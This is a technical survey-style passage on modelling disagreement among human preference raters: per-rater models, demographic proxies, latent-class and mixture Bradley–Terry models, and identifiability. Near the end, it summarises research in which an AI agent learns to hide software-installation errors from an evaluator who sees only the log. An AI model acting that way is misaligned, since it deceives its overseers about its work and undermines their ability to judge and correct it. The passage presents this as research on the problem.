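Even the spread is hard for language models to predict from the text alone. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, gave models the raters' instructions and asked what share of people would choose each label. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which were trained on problems with checkable answers. On items that strongly divided raters, the reasoning models came closer than the chat models to the true split in only 18%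 of matched comparisons. In a sample of outputs that the researchers read, the reasoning models mostly treated the instructions as if everyone would apply them in the same way. Asking a chat model to think step by step improved its predictions, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

One of the five datasets came from HelpSteer2, and all the language models did poorly on its divisive pairs. The minority share on these pairs was always between a third and a half, so a fixed guess of 50% would have been off by at most 17 percentage points. The language models were off by 20 to 29 points on average, and the best single result was 18. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

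### Four ways to represent a rater

The most direct design gives each rater an output head. A shared language model turns item i into a list of numbers, h_i, which is the same for everyone. Rater j's head is a set of weights that turns those numbers into a prediction:

P(rater j gives label y to item i) = softmax(W_j h_i + b_j)

The softmax function converts a score for each possible label into probabilities that add up to 1. Each label in the training data adjusts both the shared language model and the head of the rater who gave it. Other raters' labels don't directly change that head, so each rater must supply enough labels to train it.

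Ren and colleagues tried heads of two sizes. The small one has only the constant b_j, three numbers per rater, so it can learn only that a rater generally favours some labels. A hidden prior affects a rater's choices on some items and not others. The larger head, with 771 numbers per rater, can represent this if h_i captures the relevant features of the text.

A second design describes each rater by a short list of numbers, or vector, e_j. All raters share one network, φ, that combines the vector with the item:

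P(rater j gives label y to item i) = softmax(φ(h_i, e_j))

The formula for the p-value pair, σ(4p − 2), has the same structure but represents the rater with a single number, p. That number has a known meaning, whereas training chooses the numbers in e_j to fit the labels, and none of them has to correspond to a belief about the asker. Because φ is trained on everyone's labels, this design suits large pools of raters who each label only a few examples. Rater vectors can also go inside a reward model.

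The third design replaces the rater's identity with characteristics such as age, gender and education. The model then learns one pattern for everyone who shares them.

The fourth approach puts a rater's past labels into a language model's prompt. In *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, Sorensen and Choi (2025) first trained a model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement. They then trained it on the target dataset, with each prompt containing labels from only one rater, so that the model learned to adapt to whichever rater had given the examples. To predict a rater's label for a new item, they filled the prompt with randomly chosen examples from that rater, added the new item at the end, and took the model's probability for each possible label.

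| Design | Data it needs | Treatment of a new rater |
|---|---|---|
| Output head | Many labels per rater | Needs labels and a newly trained head |
| Rater vector | Some labels per rater, many raters | Needs a few labels to estimate the vector |
| Demographic description | Rater background, labels from similar people | Predicts at once, identically for everyone with that description |
| Past labels in the prompt | Some labels per rater | Needs a few labels but no retraining |

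### How much individual predictions gain

The Learning with Disagreements contest tested these designs on shared data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for four datasets. Teams could predict the spread of labels on each item, the label each rater gave, or both. The table compares the best predictions of individual raters' labels with a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label. For sarcasm and paraphrase, which raters judged on a numerical scale, the error is the average distance from the rater's actual rating, as a share of the scale.

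| Task | Raters | Labels per rater | Baseline error | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 37 | 24% | 16% |
| Irony | 506 | 186 | 32% | 29% |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 500 | 36% | 8% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 4 | 483 | 35% | 12% |

The largest gains came where the same four raters had labelled the whole dataset. Those raters had also explained their labels in writing, and the leading systems used the explanations, so the gains might have been smaller with labels alone. On irony, only the winning system beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. Large preference datasets are more like the datasets in the first two rows. Community Alignment, for instance, has about 65 comparisons per rater.

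Sorensen and Choi's system won overall, and most of its advantage came from the rater's own examples. The three leading systems all predicted the spread by combining individual predictions, which suggests that modelling raters can help even a developer who only wants the spread. However, every rater in the test data had also appeared in training, so the contest didn't show how well any design handles new raters.

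Ren and colleagues measured the gain from rater heads in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A model with no information about the rater scored 62.6 at predicting individual labels. The small heads raised this to 66.8 and the large heads to 72.8. But a simple count of how often each rater used each label worked about as well as the small heads, so part of the improvement may come from labelling habits, such as a reluctance to call any tweet moral.

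Averaging can also give worse predictions than training on merged labels, as Ren and colleagues found when they averaged the predictions of all 23 large heads to predict the merged label. They attribute this to the patchy overlap, because many heads had to make predictions for tweets unlike any their rater had seen.

In the small heads, two raters with similar tendencies on questions of care and harm had opposite tendencies on fairness. This is another sign that perspectives can be specific to a topic, like the priors behind the dress and the Crocs.

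### Whether demographics can stand in for perspective

Demographic descriptions are convenient because developers can use them before a rater has labelled anything, but relying on them assumes that people with the same background judge alike. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. For example, white raters may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white rater is.

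*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographics improve a model that already has a separate head for each rater. The data were 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people. One version of the model added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation, one attribute at a time. A control version had the same layers but assigned raters to groups at random. Neither version was significantly better than the model with heads alone. Among women, for instance, F1 was 62.2 with heads alone, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

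These heads had only about 22 labels each. This makes the result more striking, because information about a rater's group should help most when there is so little about the individual. But a badly trained head might also fail to use what the group layer has learned. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) make this second argument in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. They dropped the heads and gave the model each rater's whole profile, including education, politics, age, gender and race. They also trained it to place raters who agreed close together. Compared with rater heads, this raised F1 from 61 to 73 on hate speech and from 54 to 65 on a sample of the toxicity data Orlikowski and colleagues used.

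The advantage looks much smaller in the study's additional results than in its main comparison. In the main comparison, a model given only the text, which therefore made the same prediction for every rater, scored 42 on hate speech. With two other language models as the base, it scored about 70, against 71 for the version with profiles. On toxicity, the profiles still added three to four points. These additional results are still some evidence in favour of demographics.

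Some of the remaining gain may not come from demographics. A profile with enough attributes can nearly identify one person, and almost every rater in the hate-speech test set had also appeared in the training set. The model could therefore have used the profiles to recognize individual raters and learn their habits. *Beyond Consensus* cites evidence of this from Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues' *Beyond Demographics* (2025), in which language models trained on demographic details seemed to rely more on signals specific to individual raters than on group patterns. That study found no significant improvement from adding gender, age, race and education, but a relatively large one from training on individuals' own labels.

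In the contest, Sorensen and Choi found that demographics made almost no difference once the prompt contained a rater's past labels, while another team, using a smaller model, got better results by including nationality and ethnicity. Demographics seem to help a little on topics such as toxicity when a developer knows little else about the rater, and hardly at all once the developer has the rater's own labels. A stricter test would use raters the model had never seen, because the model could not have learned their individual habits.

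### Which raters the models fail

Hidden priors matter most for raters who differ from the majority, and current models predict these raters worst. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. They gave each rater a disagreement score, the average share of other raters who chose a different label for the same item. Squared prediction error rose with this score, by 2.5% of the scale's squared range per standard deviation (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 3.3%). On a 100-point scale, a model that was typically off by 20 points for a rater with an average score would be off by about 25 points for a rater one standard deviation higher.

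The number of labels a rater had given made no significant difference, which seems to conflict with the large benefit of past labels in the contest. One possible explanation is that many of the 15 algorithms mostly predict the consensus. If so, they would do well on raters who agree with others and badly on the rest, however many labels each rater had given. The study is also correlational, since the researchers did not remove labels from the same rater to see whether predictions got worse.

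A rater can have a high disagreement score because they choose at random or because their preference differs from that of most raters. Suppose a pool consists almost entirely of group 1 raters, who choose the plain response to the p-value question 77% of the time. Another group 1 rater would disagree with them 36% of the time, a rater who flips a coin 50%, and a group 2 rater 60%. Nobody can predict the coin-flipper better than chance, but a model that had learned the group 2 rater's preference could predict their choice correctly 69% of the time. Lowmanstone and colleagues' data don't show how many of the badly predicted raters are of each kind, but repeat labels would.

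In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026), 164 people chose a connecting word, such as "because" or "whereas", to express how two sentences were related. When the answers were sorted into five broad categories, a model with rater vectors predicted 84% of individual labels correctly, compared with 46% for a model that predicted the same answer for everyone. With 17 finer categories, the figures fell to 44% and 29%. Rater heads did worse than both, at 34% with five categories and 10% with 17.

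Here too, the raters who agreed least with the majority were hardest to predict. With 17 categories, the rater-vector model got 25% of their labels right, compared with 44% for those who agreed most. The number of labels a rater had given again made little difference, even though the more prolific half of the raters averaged 540 labels each and the other half 93.

The model captured some unusual raters well. One consistently preferred to read sentences as comparisons, and another preferred to read them as cause and effect. The model failed on two raters who often answered "no direct relation". After reading those cases, the researchers concluded that the two gave this answer to avoid deciding when a passage was difficult. The model could learn that they gave the answer often, but not which passages they would find difficult.

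Yung and colleagues also examined 300 labels by hand. They attributed 31% to genuine ambiguity, 15% to the mental effort the task required and 11% to error. Some of the ambiguity came from missing context, because raters saw only a sentence or two on either side of an excerpt from a novel and had to assume the rest of the story. Preference raters similarly lack context when a prompt doesn't reveal who is asking, but the researchers did not test whether the same people made similar assumptions from one excerpt to the next.

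### Scoring the predictions

The simplest score for individual predictions is the share of labels the model gets wrong. On a rating scale, the distance between the predicted and true ratings is more informative. Predicted distributions of ratings need a different measure. Suppose half the raters give a response 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5. One model predicts that everyone will give it 3, and another predicts an even split between 2 and 4. Manhattan distance, which adds up the errors in each rating's share, is the same for both predictions. Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the predicted ratings would have to move to match the true ones, so it is 2 for the first model and 1 for the second. Leonardelli and colleagues used Wasserstein distance for rating scales for this reason.

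An average over all labels can hide a complete failure on a minority. Suppose 90 raters from group 1 and 10 from group 2 judge many pairs like the p-value pair.

| Model | Correct for group 1 | Correct for group 2 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the plain response for everyone | 77% | 31% | 72% |
| Knows each rater's group | 77% | 69% | 76% |

Knowing the groups more than doubles accuracy for group 2 but adds only four points overall. If the dataset contained many pairs on which the groups agree, the overall gain could be too small to notice. A developer should therefore measure accuracy for each rater, compare raters who often disagree with the majority to those who rarely do, and report results on divisive items separately.

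Small groups make such comparisons unreliable. Zhang and Çöltekin found similar F1 scores for non-binary, male and female raters on hate speech, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from this because the test set had only 64 labels from non-binary raters. With that many labels, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

It also helps to know how much raters' inconsistency limits a model's accuracy, which one can estimate from repeat labels. If equally consistent raters give the same answer twice on a share s of two-way choices, the highest possible accuracy is (1 + √(2s − 1))/2. Group 2 raters repeat their answer 57% of the time, so even a perfect model would predict only 69% of their labels correctly.

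Finally, a developer can check whether the model is using the rater's identity. When Yung and colleagues replaced each rater's predicted label with the model's most common prediction for that item, accuracy with five categories fell from 84% to 50%, so the model had learned differences between people. *Beyond Consensus* describes a further check of whether the predictions preserve the pattern of who agrees with whom. A model might predict each group 2 rater moderately well but scatter its mistakes so that these raters no longer appear to agree with one another, and an analyst looking for groups in its predictions would miss theirs.

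## Grouping raters with latent-class models

Modeling each rater separately requires many labels from each one. If raters fall into a few groups, an analyst can pool the labels within each group, and each rater has to provide only enough labels to show which group they belong to. A latent-class model uses the same labels to estimate each group's preferences and each rater's probability of belonging to each group.

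### One true answer

Most of these methods descend from the Dawid–Skene model, which assumes one true answer per item. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, explain that each rater has a confusion matrix, a table giving the chance of each answer for each true answer. For a choice between two responses, the simplest version gives rater m a single accuracy a_m, the chance of choosing the response that is truly better. The analyst alternates between two steps:

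1. Given the raters' accuracies, calculate how probable it is that each response is the better one. Every vote adds log(a_m / (1 − a_m)) to the log odds of the response it favours.
2. Given those probabilities, set each rater's accuracy to the expected share of their votes that went to the better response.

Statisticians call this alternation the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm.

Suppose seven raters from group 1 and three from group 2 judge many pairs like the p-value pair, and the analyst starts from the majority vote. The majority usually favours the plain response, so the algorithm converges on it as the true answer and estimates an accuracy of 77% for group 1 and 31% for group 2. Because 31% is below one half, a group 2 rater's vote has a weight of −0.8, compared with +1.2 for group 1, so a group 2 vote for the technical response counts as evidence for the plain one. If three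 group 1 raters choose the plain response and two group 2 raters choose the technical one, the log odds of the plain response are 3 × 1.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 5.2, a probability of 99.5%. With three raters from group 1 and seven from group 2, the technical response would become the true answer and group 1 would be estimated as the less accurate group.

A minority that disagrees on only some pairs looks careless instead. Suppose half the pairs don't divide the groups, and on those everyone chooses the better response 77% of the time. A group 2 rater's accuracy then averages 54%, close to that of a rater who answers at random, usually called a "spammer". Some later versions add a difficulty for each item, but an item's difficulty is the same for every rater, so it can't represent a pair on which two groups have opposite answers.

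Grouping raters doesn't solve this problem if the model still assumes that each item has one true answer. *Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing* (Moreno, Teh and colleagues, 2014) sorts raters into groups such as experts, novices, spammers and adversaries, but estimates a single answer per item. Group 2 would appear as adversaries. The researchers suggest banning spammers and paying experts more, which in preference data could mean paying people to agree with the majority.

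Moreno and colleagues' way of forming groups is still useful because the analyst doesn't have to fix the number of groups in advance. It uses the Chinese restaurant process as a prior. A new rater joins an existing group with probability proportional to its size, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant α. If α is 1 and the existing groups have seven and three members, these probabilities are 7/11, 3/11 and 1/11 before the analyst sees any of the rater's labels. With few labels, the prior keeps most raters in one group, and more groups emerge as labels accumulate. Moreno and colleagues also found that groups were fewer and easier to interpret when members' error rates could vary around a group average instead of being identical.

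### Several answer keys

A model of hidden priors has to let each group of raters, sometimes called a school of thought, have its own correct answers. Anthropologists introduced cultural consensus theory in the 1980s. In *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, Gürkan and Suchow (2023) compare the theory's original problem to marking a test while working out its answer key. The theory offers both a test for whether there is a single shared key and models with several keys.

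*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) describes the standard model for true-or-false questions, in which people either know the consensus answer or guess. If rater i knows the answer with probability D_i, and "true" and "false" are correct equally often, then the correlation between the answers of raters i and j is D_i × D_j. A single number per rater, called competence, therefore explains the whole pattern of agreement.

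Analysts can test for a single consensus by calculating the correlation between every two raters and finding the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, which measure how much of the agreement each underlying dimension explains. If the raters share one answer key, the first eigenvalue should be far larger than the second. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) treats a low ratio of the first to the second as a sign that there is no consensus.

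The table shows the test applied to 40 hypothetical raters who judge many pairs, with the order of the responses shuffled. On pairs that don't divide the groups, each rater again chooses the better response 77% of the time.

| Raters | Pairs that divide the groups | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 from group 1 | None, half or all | 12.2 | 0.7 | 17 |
| 20 from each group | Half | 6.9 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
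| 20 from each group | All | 9.4 | 0.9 | 11 |

The test finds the two groups when they disagree on half the pairs, but not when they disagree on all of them. Group 2's key is then the reverse of group 1's, so one dimension explains both, with positive scores for one group and negative scores for the other. An analyst should therefore check the signs of the scores as well as the ratio. Pothugunta and Lalor's formula for competence uses the absolute value of each score, which would hide the split. Including pairs on which the groups should agree also helps.

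Pothugunta and Lalor caution that high competence means only closeness to the majority's answers. McCoy and Prelec allow for a minority to be right. They also ask people to predict how others will answer, and on a two-way question they favour the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Someone who knows that the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg may well expect most people to say Philadelphia, so Harrisburg can be more popular than predicted even when most people get the question wrong. McCoy and Prelec are still looking for one correct answer, however.

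Using AI judges may hide a lack of consensus. Pothugunta and Lalor gave World Values Survey questions to ten language models and compared their answers with those of people in ten countries. The first dimension explained more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's answers on 10 of 12 topics in the more ethnically mixed countries, and on 8 of 12 in the others. Part of this difference may come from the procedure, because the researchers removed random variation from the models' answers and used only six prompts per model.

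Gürkan and Suchow build on a version of the theory with several keys, designed for ratings on a continuous scale. Each rater i follows the key of one group g, and their rating of item k (after a transformation that removes the ends of the scale) is

x_ik = a_i × (T_gk + ε_ik) + b_i

T_gk is the group's answer, and ε_ik is random error, which is smaller for competent raters and easy items. b_i is a rater's tendency to rate high or low, and a_i is a rater's tendency to use the extremes or the middle of the scale. Two raters who share opinions but use the scale differently can therefore belong to the same group.

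In this version each key is a lookup table, so a group's answer to one question can't help predict its answer to a similar one. This seriously limits the model's use for preference data, where many prompts appear only once. Gürkan and Suchow replace the table with a weighted sum of features that a pretrained neural network extracts from the item. Each group has its own weights, and the number of groups can grow with the data. Gürkan and Suchow report good predictions for new items in domains such as risk, leadership and humour, even with few ratings.

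### A mixture of Bradley–Terry models

The same idea works for comparisons if each group has its own Bradley–Terry scores. Let η_g be the share of raters in group g and r_g the scores that group gives to responses. The probability of all the labels from rater i is then

P(labels of rater i) = Σ_g η_g × L_ig, where L_ig = Π_j σ(r_g(chosen response in pair j) − r_g(rejected response in pair j))

The formula multiplies a rater's labels together within each group before averaging over groups, because a rater stays in the same group from one pair to the next. An analyst fits the model with the EM algorithm:

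1. Choose a number of groups, give them equal sizes and start each with different scores.
2. Calculate each rater's probability of belonging to each group: γ_ig = η_g × L_ig / Σ_h η_h × L_ih.
3. Set each group's size, η_g, to the average of γ_ig over raters.
4. Refit each group's scores with the usual Bradley–Terry penalty, counting every label from rater i with weight γ_ig.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the fit stops improving.

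If the analyst already knows the value of p in each of the two groups, and the groups are equal in size, only step 2 remains. A rater who chooses the plain response once belongs to group 1 with probability 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.31) = 0.71. The rater described earlier, who chose it on four of five such pairs, has odds of 13 to 1 of belonging to group 1, or a probability of 0.93. Assigning every rater to the more probable group would misplace 27% of raters after one label, 13% after five and 1.5% after twenty.

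Usually the analyst must also discover the groups' preferences. The table shows how the algorithm does this from a poor starting guess when a very large number of raters each label five such pairs.

| | Group 1 chooses plain | Group 2 chooses plain | Share in group 1 | Chance that the four-of-five rater is in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 60% | 40% | 50% | 77% |
| After one round | 68% | 38% | 53% | 86% |
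| After two rounds | 72% | 33% | 53% | 91% |
| Final result | 77% | 31% | 50% | 93% |

If both groups started at the same value, they would never separate. Every rater would have a 50% chance of belonging to each, and both groups would stay at 54%. Starting points whose problems are less obvious can also leave the algorithm stuck at a poor fit, so it makes sense to try several and keep the best fit.

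Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use these steps to train a separate language model for each group without first fitting a reward model. They start the algorithm from a simpler clustering of the raters and assume that the prompts a rater sees are unrelated to the rater's group. This assumption would fail if a developer sent statistics prompts mainly to statisticians, or if raters wrote their own prompts.

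One test used 1,500 simulated raters based on opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions each. The algorithm's best model for each country predicted an average of 73.5% of new preferences correctly, compared with 73.0% for one model trained on everyone and 74.0% for models trained with the true countries. Knowing the country therefore improved accuracy by only one percentage point, and the algorithm achieved about half of that gain. Finding real groups may not improve predictions much if the groups mostly agree.

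### What the labels can identify

The algorithm always returns groups, even if the data can't determine them. Whether the data can determine them depends on how many labels each rater gives and what kind of choice raters make.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one two-way choice per rater is not enough, in general, to recover the groups. Suppose half the raters score responses using some set of weights on the responses' features, and the other half use exactly the opposite weights. If the first half scores A above B by z, the share of all raters choosing A is ½σ(z) + ½σ(−z) = 50%, where σ is the logistic function. This holds for any z, so the data look the same as if every rater chose at random.

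*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives another example of two divided populations that look alike. In the first population, half the raters like responses 1 and 2 better than all the others, and the other half like them less. In the second, half the raters like response 1 best and response 2 least, and the other half prefer the reverse. If the preferences are equally strong, every pair of responses splits the raters 50–50 in both populations. In this example too, each population consists of two equal groups with exactly opposite scores.

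The main result in the same paper seems to contradict these examples. It shows that comparisons of at least five responses are enough to identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models "generically", meaning in all but a negligible set of cases. Four responses are too few because they form only six pairs, while the mixture has seven unknowns (three score gaps for each group, plus the groups' relative size). With five responses, there are ten pairs and nine unknowns. Proving that the ten shares do determine the nine unknowns required algebraic geometry and computer algebra.

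The results are compatible because perfectly opposed groups of equal size belong to the negligible set. If one group made up 51% of raters, the population would no longer be an exact mirror image. But labels on a pair with gaps of 1.2 and −1.2 would then split 50.5 to 49.5, and an analyst would need about 35,000 of them to distinguish that from an even split. The theorem assumes that the analyst knows every share exactly, so it doesn't show how many labels a real project would need. It also covers only two groups.

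*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about the raters, no algorithm can always learn which response has the highest average reward across rater types. In one version of the proof, almost all raters are indifferent and a small minority determines the average ranking, so the labels come arbitrarily close to 50–50 on every pair. This result also concerns the worst case, whereas Zhang and colleagues exclude exceptional populations and assume perfect data.

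Chidambaram and colleagues recommend asking each rater to choose the best of three responses. Suppose half the raters give a plain, an intermediate and a technical response scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. If raters compare two responses at a time, each response wins half of its comparisons, just as it would if raters had no preference. If they choose among all three, 44% pick the plain response, 12% the intermediate one and 44% the technical one, whereas raters with no preference would pick each a third of the time. The intermediate response's low share shows that the raters are divided.

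A theorem from econometrics, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to preference data, shows that three-way choices can identify any number of groups, or a continuum. It assumes that a rater's score is a weighted sum of known features and that these features vary enough. Tang (2020), in *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, reaches a similar conclusion for two groups when the analyst has both two-way and three-way choices. Three responses are always enough if the groups are the same size, though rare exceptions are possible if they are not.

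A developer who keeps rater identifiers can also use several two-way choices from each person. If each rater labels three pairs of the same kind as the p-value pair, that is enough in principle to identify two groups. This is because the shares of raters who chose the plain option zero, one, two or three times give three independent figures for three unknowns.

| Result | Labels from each rater | What it assumes | What the labels identify |
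|---|---|---|---|
| Chidambaram and colleagues, negative result | One two-way choice | Any mixture of raters | Not the groups, in general |
| Zhang and colleagues | One two-way choice | Two groups, at least five responses, every pair compared | Both groups, with negligible exceptions |
| Tang | One two-way or three-way choice | Two groups of known size | Both groups, with negligible exceptions |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, three-way result | One three-way choice | Scores are weighted sums of varied features | The whole distribution of preferences |
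| Chidambaram and colleagues, repeated choices | Many varied two-way choices | Scores are weighted sums of features | Each rater's own weights |

The last option can require many labels from each rater, because the number needed grows with the number of features. Rankings require less labeling per rater. Zhang and colleagues show that full rankings of only four responses are enough to identify two groups for almost all parameter values, because all the comparisons in a ranking come from the same person. A developer who splits rankings into pairs without recording who made them can no longer tell which comparisons came from the same person.

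Identifiable groups can still be hard to learn. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated raters who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made one choice each. When raters chose between two options, the best models predicted 52% and 55% of the choices of the two opposite personalities. With three options, they predicted 58% for both. Models trained on the true personalities reached 76% and 77%.

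### Choosing the number of groups

Adding groups always improves the fit to the labels used to fit the model, so a better fit alone doesn't justify another group. Moreno and colleagues note that analysts commonly choose the number of groups with cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to fit it, or the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. They object that cross-validation needs known true answers and that testing many different numbers of groups takes a lot of computation. The first objection doesn't apply to a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, because the analyst can check its predictions against raters' own labels.

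A sensible test uses raters whose labels were left out when fitting the groups. The analyst estimates each new rater's group from some of their labels, then predicts the rest. In the p-value example, a single-group model would predict 54% of the remaining labels correctly. A two-group model would predict 67% correctly with each new rater's group estimated from five labels, and 73% if the groups were known. Adding a third group would not improve the predictions.

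The analyst can also refit the model to random subsets of the raters and labels, and record how often each pair of raters lands in the same group. If two raters share a group in one run but not in the next, the boundary between their groups depends on chance. But stable groups need not be separate types of people. If beliefs vary gradually, the algorithm may still divide the range at nearly the same point each time.

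The groups are therefore worth comparing with a continuous alternative, in which each rater has their own belief p about how likely the asker is to be a beginner. The table shows how many times raters would choose the plain response on five pairs like the p-value pair if these beliefs were spread evenly from 7.5% to 100%.

| Plain choices out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
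| Two groups | 8% | 18% | 19% | 19% | 22% | 14% |
| Continuous range of beliefs | 9% | 17% | 20% | 21% | 20% | 13% |

An analyst would need thousands of raters to tell whether raters form two groups or vary continuously in their beliefs. Collecting more labels per rater helps much more than adding raters. With 20 labels each, 6% of raters would choose the plain response 10 to 12 times if there were two groups, compared with 16% if beliefs were continuous.

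Chidambaram and colleagues accept that real preferences probably lie on a continuum, but defend discrete groups as a common approximation that is easier to interpret and to estimate from limited data. This approximation is reasonable if the groups predict new raters' preferences about as well as the continuous model does. An analyst should then describe the groups as a convenient summary, not as kinds of people.

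### Groups that don't share an assumption

A group can be stable and predict labels well even if it doesn't reflect who raters think is asking. The simplest case is careless raters, who answer at random and whom the algorithm may therefore group together, with score gaps all close to zero. They would choose each response about half the time even on pairs where everyone else agrees, such as a correct answer and an obviously wrong one. In the repeat-label test that Saravanan and colleagues analyse, they would also contradict themselves about half the time. Raters who are torn over the p-value pair would contradict themselves that often on that pair, but not on the obvious ones.

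A shared response habit, such as choosing whichever response comes first, can look more like a preference. Raters with this habit do agree with one another across many pairs, so the algorithm has good reason to group them. Swapping the order reveals the habit, and an analyst can remove it by adding a term to the model:

P(rater i in group g chooses A over B) = σ(r_g(A) − r_g(B) + b_i × s)

where s is +1 if A comes first and −1 if B does, and b_i is the strength of the rater's habit. This works only if the developer has shuffled the order. A preference for longer responses needs a similar term for length, but length is harder to interpret, because a rater may prefer longer answers for good reasons.

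Membership probabilities can be high even when the algorithm has cut a continuum into groups. Suppose a rater chooses the plain response on 60 of 100 pairs. The two-group model would assign this rater to group 1 with a probability above 99.9%, because the answers fit group 2 even worse. Yet under the model, fewer than one in a thousand group 1 raters would choose the plain response so rarely. The analyst can detect this problem by checking whether raters within each group vary more than the model predicts. Another sign is that the best number of groups keeps rising as labels accumulate.

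Raters may also group differently on different topics, as people did by the colours they saw in the dress and the Crocs. Suppose raters split into two groups over who they assume asks statistics questions, and into two unrelated groups over who they assume asks medical questions. A model that assigns each rater to one group for all topics would need four groups, and a third unrelated split would raise that to eight. If the number of groups multiplies as topics are added, the analyst should fit each topic separately. When a rater's group on one topic doesn't predict their group on another, the rater's group has to be estimated separately for each topic, which requires enough labels from that rater on each one.

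## Finding which assumption divides the groups

A latent-class model can show that group 2 reliably prefers the technical response to questions like "What is a p-value?", but not why. These raters may picture a student asking, or they may think technical answers are better for everyone. Labels collected on the prompt alone fit both explanations equally well, so hiring more raters wouldn't distinguish them.

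### Beliefs and values in the same choice

The gap a rater sees between two responses is an average over the people who might be asking. Let p(z) be the probability that a group gives to asker z, and Δ(z) how much better the group thinks response A is than B for that asker. The difference between two groups' gaps has a value part and a belief part:

gap₁ − gap₂ = Σ_z p₁(z) × [Δ₁(z) − Δ₂(z)] (values) + Σ_z Δ₂(z) × [p₁(z) − p₂(z)] (beliefs)

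*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same algebra to divide a reward model's error into mistakes about the context and mistakes about what is best in a given context.

The labels reveal only the total difference between the two groups' gaps. In the p-value example, the gaps are 1.2 and −0.8, so the total is 2. If the groups share the same values, the value part is 0 and the belief part is 2 × 0.5 + (−2) × (−0.5) = 2. Suppose instead that group 2 also puts the chance of a beginner at 80%, but thinks the technical response is 0.8 points better for every reader. The belief part is then 0, and the value part is 0.8 × 2.8 + 0.2 × (−1.2) = 2.

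Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, which is compatible with every reward function because some planner produces exactly that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

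Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because a realistic explanation has to list human biases, which makes it longer than some unrealistic ones. For example, it takes very few words to say that people want exactly what they do and pursue it perfectly, or that they want the opposite of everything they do and always fail to get it. Observing the person in more situations doesn't necessarily help either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

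These rival explanations are absurd as psychology, but it is still true that no experiment can separate raters' beliefs from their values unless the developer makes two assumptions. The first is that raters try to choose the response that would serve the asker best. The second is that telling raters who is asking changes their beliefs but not their values. Both assumptions are plausible for most raters.

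### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put the evaluator's beliefs into the Bradley–Terry formula. Their evaluator doesn't see everything an AI agent did, so they compare two observations, o and o′, by averaging over what might have happened in each case:

P(evaluator prefers o to o′) = σ(β × (expected value given o − expected value given o′))

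"When Your AIs Deceive You" gives an example in which an agent installs software and can hide error messages, and the evaluator sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention one of the packages, the agent may have skipped it, or may have tried to install it, failed and hidden the error. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, training on their feedback teaches the agent to hide errors. A more suspicious evaluator with the same values could prefer a log that shows the error.

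A developer who knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly still can't always work out the evaluator's values. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the developer can learn only the average value of those two outcomes from the evaluator's choices. The p-value example has the same problem. Suppose the developer knows that group 2 puts the chance of a beginner at 30%. Adding 0.7 to the group's gap for beginners and subtracting 0.3 from its gap for students leaves the average at −0.8, so every choice on the bare prompt stays the same. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the choices leave undetermined about the evaluator's values.

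They also simulated an evaluator in four versions of the software task. Standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three versions, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. They assume a single evaluator whose beliefs the developer knows, and note that beliefs can differ from person to person.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when the ambiguity disappears. They assume that a person evaluates behaviour as a sum over features, with the value the person places on each feature multiplied by how strongly they believe it is present. In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories that contain different amounts of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings of −3, 1, 0 and 4 give four equations,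 whose only solution is that she values these features at −2, 2, 1 and −1.

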